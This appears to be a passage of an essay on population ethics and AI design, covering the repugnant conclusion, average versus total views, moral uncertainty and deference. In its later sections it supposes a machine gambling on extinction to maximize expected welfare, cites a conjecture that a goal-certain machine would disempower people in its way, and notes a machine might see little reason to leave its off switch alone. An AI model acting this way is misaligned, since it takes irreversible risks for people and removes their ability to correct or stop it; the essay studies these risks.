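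Dominance Addition and Inequality Aversion are the easiest conditions to doubt. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius grants that an egalitarian might object to A+ because it introduces so much inequality. But giving up Dominance Addition doesn't solve the problem. Arrhenius's 2000 theorem doesn't assume it, and still shows that any complete ranking meeting three other weak conditions leads to the repugnant conclusion, leads to the sadistic conclusion, or ranks some unequal population above an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare.

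The move from A+ to B looks doubtful because a million people lose 99 units each so that 100 million can gain 1 each. Arrhenius replies by deriving Inequality Aversion from smaller trades, in which one of the best-off people loses slightly and many of the worst-off each gain at least as much. Parfit thought even small trades might leave two populations only roughly comparable, because the best things in life would get slightly worse. But the best things needn't change, since two populations could contain equally good art and friendship and differ only in how evenly people share the pain.

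The missing axioms that Russell hopes for would help only if they gave a reason to drop one of these conditions, and the candidates so far may disappoint him. *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears, 2022) cites recent work that applies principles of rational choice under risk to population ethics. Those principles are closely related to the axioms Russell has in mind, and they point toward adding up welfare, which leads to the repugnant conclusion.

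### Accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers give up the Quality Condition. Michael Huemer argued in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) that lives with low but positive welfare are valuable, so enough of them can outweigh any number of very happy lives. On this approach, the principles that lead to the repugnant conclusion are more convincing than the intuition against it. Parfit moved some way toward this approach at the end of his life. *Repugnant conclusions* (Spears and Budolfson, 2021) quotes his last paper, where he says it was a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible.

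A designer who accepts the repugnant conclusion can use the total view, which is at least consistent. But Arrhenius showed that anyone who accepts the repugnant conclusion but rejects the very repugnant one faces another impossibility theorem. The designer therefore also has to accept that enough barely good lives can make up for a million terrible ones.

*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021) is a joint statement by Stéphane Zuber and 28 other economists and philosophers. According to Sakamoto's *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2024), it makes the more modest claim that avoiding the repugnant conclusion should not be the main and exclusive goal of the search for a good theory. Someone can agree with that and still think Z is worse than A. For a designer, this means the repugnant conclusion counts against a rule that leads to it but need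 not disqualify the rule.

### Whether any rule avoids it

Spears and Budolfson argue that every plausible rule leads to some version of the repugnant conclusion. Philosophers usually compare A with Z as if nobody else existed. In practice, any choice adds people to a world that already contains others, and this changes what the average view recommends.

In one of their examples, ten people already have lives at −10. A planner can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth of a unit above zero. Adding the ten happy people raises the average from −10 to −0.5. Adding the 10,000 raises it to about −0.01, so the average view favors adding 10,000 lives barely worth living. The total view favors adding the ten happy people unless the alternative is more than 90 million of the barely worthwhile lives.

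This weakens the case for choosing the average view to escape the repugnant conclusion, but the two views still differ. On the total view, enough barely good lives are the better addition no matter who else exists, whereas on the average view that depends on how well off the other people are.

Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that when a choice leaves a large enough population unaffected, the average view agrees with a critical-level view whose threshold is that population's average welfare. They argue that the real unaffected population is much larger than present humanity, since it includes animals and everyone who has already died.

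In the settlement example, suppose 100 billion people have already lived, at an average welfare of zero, and the machine includes them in its average. The best number of settlers on the average view then rises from one to about 9.1 billion, close to the total view's 10 billion. If the past average was 1 instead, the best number is about 3.55 billion, close to the answer with a critical level of 1. So the average view leads to Russell's tiny population only if the machine leaves out past people. If it includes them, its advice depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems irrelevant to how many people should live in a new settlement.

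### Giving up an axiom

Sakamoto tries to find a rule that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion while keeping the standard axioms of welfare economics. Those axioms require the rule to treat everyone alike, to count any change that benefits one person and harms no one as an improvement, to allow transfers from better-off to worse-off people, and to be continuous, meaning that its ranking doesn't jump when people's welfare changes slightly.

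Sakamoto's rule gives up a condition called monotonicity for the addition of zero well-being. Under this condition, adding one person with a neutral life need not make things worse, provided everyone else's welfare rises enough. A population's value under the rule is the sum of two parts. One grows with total welfare but never passes a ceiling. The other is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which is the nth root of all n welfare levels multiplied together, and it is zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below.

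Suppose the ceiling is 10. Trillions of people at welfare 100 then have a value of nearly 110, while the value of a population at welfare 1 can never exceed 11, however large the population is, so the rule blocks the repugnant conclusion. But adding one person with a neutral life to the trillions cuts their value to below 10, and no improvement in the other lives can make up for the loss.

Sakamoto also describes a rule that keeps monotonicity and gives up continuity. It ranks populations first by how much negative welfare they contain and uses happiness only to break ties, so one slightly miserable person outweighs any amount of happiness. Sakamoto considers both rules unacceptable.

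The rule with the geometric mean has a further problem in practice. Any realistic population that includes the past contains somebody whose life was not worth living, and one such life makes the geometric mean zero for every option. That leaves only the part with the ceiling, which in its simplest form ranks populations exactly as the total view does, so the rule no longer protects against the repugnant conclusion.

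Slightly stronger versions of the requirements bring the impossibility back, and Sakamoto ends with two kinds of rule without choosing between them. A designer can keep independence, the axiom that people unaffected by a choice should make no difference to it. Critical-level views do this, but if the threshold is low, an enormous population just above it can be better than any population of very happy people. If the threshold is high, one person exactly at it is better than billions just below it. The designer can instead give up independence and let a machine's advice about future people depend on the welfare of people long dead.

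## Acting while the rule is disputed

A designer doesn't need to settle the dispute if every plausible rule leads to the same plan, so it makes sense to check that first. Russell's example, climate policy, is a good test because economists have already calculated what some of the rules imply.

### Whether the rules disagree about the climate

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, wrote that whether society promotes total or average well-being "will make a great difference to the conclusions we reach". Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, reply that governments may already know enough to choose well. Suppose each further step in decarbonizing the economy raises both total and average welfare. Stopping at 90% might be much worse than 100% on the total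 view and only slightly worse on the average view, but both views favor 100%. Economists call this a corner solution, because the best option lies at the edge of the available range.

*Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy* (Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, 2017) uses DICE, a model that compares the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming. For each of the United Nations' low, medium and high population projections, extended past 2100, it calculates the carbon price that maximizes total welfare over time and the price that maximizes the sum of each period's average welfare. Both calculations discount later welfare. Switching from the low projection to the high one raises the best carbon price in 2025 by 85% on the total view, because more people would suffer the damage, but by only 5% on the average view.

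They also compared the projections themselves, each with its best climate policy. With the medium projection set at 100, the values are:

| | Low population | Medium population | High population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average view | 100.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Total view | 40.4 | 100 | 192.3 |

Budolfson and Spears, who both worked on this model, conclude in a later chapter that uncertainty about population ethics is not an important problem for policy. They point out that both views call for bigger emissions cuts than governments are making, and probably bigger than is politically feasible. If the only realistic choice is to cut emissions as fast as possible, it hardly matters for policy which view is right.

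That is a fair answer about carbon prices, but Russell was worried about climate solutions that limit population, and the average and total views conflict on those. The low population projection is slightly better than the medium one on the average view. On the total view it is less than half as good, even though the smaller population saves tens of billions of dollars a year in near-term climate spending.

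The size of the gap depends partly on the zero point. By default, DICE puts it at an income of $3,775 per person per year. Moving it doesn't change the best carbon price, because the model takes the population as given. But a higher zero point would shrink the larger population's advantage, and a high enough one would reverse it.

Budolfson and Spears have two further replies. First, population changes too slowly to help much with the climate. Even if birth and death rates moved to replacement levels overnight, the world would have about 9 billion people in 2050 instead of 10 billion, and emissions would be only about 10% lower. Second, the average view also often favors more people once it includes past people, who were probably worse off than future people will be. Scovronick and colleagues averaged within each period, which leaves out past people.

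These replies are persuasive for governments over the next few decades, but weaker for a capable machine, which might have many more options. Arrhenius and colleagues acknowledge that a politician trading climate policy against health care needs to know how much worse 95% decarbonization is than 100%, and the views disagree about that even when they agree on the best option. A machine weighing the climate against everything else people want would face such trade-offs all the time.

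### Larger futures

Arrhenius and colleagues also suggest that policymakers could set the impossibility theorems aside, because the theorems allow populations of any size and real populations are limited. A designer could use the total view up to some enormous population and leave the ranking open beyond it. That rule does not imply the repugnant conclusion, which says that for every happy population, some larger drab one is better. But one of the limits they mention is 10⁵⁸ people, an estimate of how many simulated human lives a superintelligence could create. On the total view, anything over a trillion people at welfare 1 is already better than ten billion at 100, so this limit would rule out very few of the outcomes Russell fears.

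The choice of rule also matters most in the far future. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that a future can look wonderful by present standards and still fall far short of the best one humanity could achieve. In his illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but if it survives, its future is only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 2% of the best future's value (20% × 10%). Making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much.

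The 10% figure depends heavily on how one compares populations. On the total view, a happy civilization that never leaves Earth has a tiny fraction of the value of a settled galaxy. On an average view that counts only future people, the two are equally valuable if lives are equally good in both. *No easy eutopia*, an essay in the series that MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, measures such differences with gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a fifty-fifty gamble between it and near-term extinction is better than getting the other for certain.

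Suppose a machine could try to settle a thousand planets, each as populous and happy as Earth. If it maximized expected total welfare, it would give up a safe future on Earth for a 1% chance of success and a 99% chance of extinction, because a 1% chance of a thousand Earths has the expected value of ten Earths. On the average view just described, it would have no reason to take any risk.

### Weighting the theories by probability

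When the rules disagree, a designer could give each theory a probability and choose the plan with the highest expected moral value. To calculate this, the designer multiplies a plan's value on each theory by that theory's probability and adds the results. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017), Greaves and Ord find this method plausible because people already treat uncertainty about facts this way. They think it is better than following the most probable theory. If that theory has a probability of only 10%, following it could mean choosing a plan that is 90% likely to be much worse than an alternative.

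The theories first need a common scale. In an example from Greaves and Ord, one population has 4 people at welfare 50 and another has 16 people at 25. The second has a total that is 200 higher and an average that is 25 lower. If the total and average views are equally probable and the numbers are taken at face value, the second population ranks higher overall. But multiplying every average by a million leaves the average view's own ranking unchanged, and then the first population ranks higher overall. One remedy is to scale the theories so that both assign the same value to a case where there is no reason for them to differ, such as a benefit to people who already exist.

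Suppose a machine gives the total view a probability of 1% and the average view 99%, and the two agree on the value of raising the welfare of 10 billion people by one. A one-point rise in the average then counts for 10 billion, so the value of a population is

0.01 × total welfare + 0.99 × 10 billion × average welfare.

Ten billion people at welfare 100 have a value of 1 trillion. A population of N people at welfare 1 has a value of 0.01N + 9.9 billion, which is higher once N passes about 99 trillion. If the total view were certain, the larger population would have the higher value once N passed 1 trillion, so 99% certainty that the total view is wrong makes the required population only about 99 times larger. Lowering the total view's probability to one in 10,000 raises the threshold to about 9,900 trillion people.

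This happens because the average can fall by only 99 points however many people there are, while the total keeps growing. Greaves and Ord show the same for several other rivals, including simple person-affecting views. In one of their cases, people alive now could accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century to start settling 100,000 planets. Each settlement would last 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. The gain on the total view is 100 million times the loss on a person-affecting view, so a probability of slightly more than one in 100 million for the total view is enough to favor settling the planets.

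Strictly, the theory that dominates is a blend of the total view and any critical-level views. Suppose the machine divides its 1% equally between the total view and a critical-level view with a threshold of 5. Together they are equivalent to a single view with a threshold of 2.5. Adding people at welfare 1 then makes things worse, but about 194 trillion people at welfare 3 would still be better than ten billion at 100.

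This gives a solid basis for Russell's doubts on page 226 about averaging over moral theories. A designer who rejects the repugnant conclusion but can't rule out the total view gets something very close to that conclusion anyway. Eckersley makes the related point that if total wellbeing is traded off against average wellbeing at a fixed rate, a rate that seems sensible for today's population could make the average almost irrelevant once technology allows a much larger population.

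Greaves and Ord compare the result to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. Maximizing expected value seems to require handing it over, however unlikely the stranger is to be telling the truth. They suggest correcting expected-value reasoning only for tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, since it works well for ordinary decisions such as insuring a house. But they also say an honest inquirer should probably give the total view at least 1% credence. A correction that applied only to far smaller probabilities would not change the result in the 99-trillion example.

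Another approach is to scale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst available plans is the same under each. With only two plans, the average view then determines the choice because it has 99% of the weight. But the scale depends on which plans are available, so adding a bad plan that nobody would choose can change the machine's recommendation.

### Building doubt into the objective

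Eckersley thinks designers of high-stakes systems should stop looking for a complete ranking. Even a system that learns its ranking from people has to override some of their conflicting answers. He proposes an objective that includes uncertainty about the ranking, and he proves how much uncertainty is needed.

His first result is that a machine that can leave comparisons undecided must leave at least two of the conflicting conditions uncertain. In Arrhenius's cycle of four populations, A+ is at least as good as A, B is at least as good as A+, D is better than B, and A is at least as good as D. The first three judgments imply that D is better than A, so a machine that accepts them can't leave the fourth open. It must also leave one of the first three open, such as the comparison between A+ and B, so that the remaining judgments no longer imply that D is better than A.

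In the second version, the machine gives each comparison a probability. Any consistent ranking of the four populations breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each condition must add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or more. In a cycle with n steps, at least one must be 1/n or more. Hardly anyone doubts that D, where everyone is better off, is better than B. If the machine gives that comparison a probability of 100%, at least one of the other three conditions has a probability of a third or more of being broken.

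Probabilities like these measure how likely one population is to be better, not by how much, so a 1% chance that the total view is right can't dominate the decision. But they don't always give the machine a clear choice. Suppose four rankings are equally likely, and each breaks a different one of the four conditions. Every judgment in the cycle then has a 75% chance of being right. A machine that followed the more likely judgment in each pair would go from A to A+, to B, to D, and back to A. If it instead looked for the population most likely to be best overall, it would find a four-way tie at 25%.

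Eckersley suggests a machine should take the action most likely to be best only if that action is more likely to be best than the next one by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Other possibilities are choosing at random among well-supported options, doing more research, or doing nothing, though doing nothing also affects how many people will exist. He admits none of these approaches is ideal.

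His second reason for wanting uncertain objectives is an unproven conjecture that a powerful machine that is certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower anyone who might get in its way, while one that is uncertain of its goal usually won't. This resembles Russell's argument about the off switch.

In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester (2019) argue that this kind of impossibility theorem doesn't apply if the ranking takes into account the mental states of the people making it. The theorem compares only finished populations, but people also care about where they start and how they get to the outcome. Aliman and Kester suggest that people already living in a world like Z might be horrified by a plan to reach A, because getting there could involve a mass die-off or genocide. They want utility to depend on the starting point, the action and the outcome,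 and they suggest using virtual reality to give people a better sense of possible futures before they rate them.

They are right that the route matters, and Arrhenius's conditions set it aside by holding other things equal. But the conflict can return from any starting point. If people alive today picture all four populations as futures they could reach by equally harmless routes, and still accept all four judgments, their answers form the same cycle. The example of people in Z is also awkward, because if a machine led humanity to such a world, the people there might approve of staying and so support an outcome that earlier people would have rejected. Virtual reality could correct a mistaken picture of a life barely worth living, but it can't let anyone experience what it means for there to be 99 trillion such lives.

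### Deferring to people

If the designer has the AI ask for supervision, the analysis of the assistance game and its off switch applies again, and the case for deferring depends on how good the human's judgment is. The earlier plan had a 60% chance of being worth +5 and a 40% chance of −5. If the owner recognizes which case is real with probability p, the expected value of asking first is 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2. That is 3 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for one who guesses at random. Acting at once is worth 1, so asking is better only if the owner is right more than 60% of the time.

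Most owners would easily pass that test for a holiday plan. In population ethics, the experts disagree and nobody knows how to score the answers. The machine might therefore conclude that it has little to learn by asking, which would weaken its reason to leave the switch alone. A designer who still wants it to defer needs another justification, such as people's right to make such decisions even if they make them badly.

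Inconsistent answers cause a different problem. Suppose people accept all four of Arrhenius's judgments and the machine proposes one change at a time. They approve the move from A to A+, then to B, then to D, although they would have rejected D if asked to compare it directly with A. They consented to every step, but whoever chose the order of the questions controlled the result. Eckersley warns that people can easily make chains of decisions with bad consequences, especially when they rely on software they are not inclined to question. A machine could reduce this danger by showing people where a series of steps leads before they approve the first one, though they would still have to resolve the conflict this exposes.

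If people are simply undecided, the AI can try to give them time. MacAskill favors aiming for a state he calls viatopia, in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and society makes major decisions after careful reflection. He thinks committing now to one vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake. Delay suits choices that can wait, such as how densely to settle distant planets. It helps less with climate policy, because waiting also affects who is born.

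A more radical option is to stop using machines to add up preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. There would be many systems, each with its own norms, rather than one powerful system serving the combined preferences of humanity.

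People can agree on a norm without agreeing on how to rank populations, which avoids part of the problem. For example, they might decide that a climate adviser must report how each plan would affect the number of people and their quality of life, but must never recommend a plan because of its effect on population size. Supporters of the total view and the average view could both accept that norm, and the adviser wouldn't need a zero point or a rule for comparing A with Z.

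Somebody still has to choose the plan, though, and it will affect population even if the adviser is silent. Systems with narrow roles can also face the problem. Eckersley notes that a system for allocating doctors' time and laboratory tests already has to trade off people's life span, quality of life and fertility. Many such systems could together change how many people are born, even though none of them was supposed to decide that.

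The proposal therefore leaves much of the question to the people who agree on the norms. They can bargain, set limits and revise a decision later without a complete ranking of populations. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all relevant stakeholders to take part, which is impossible for people who don't exist yet. The negotiators would have to decide who represents those people, and whether those people include anyone who will exist only if the negotiators choose a larger population.
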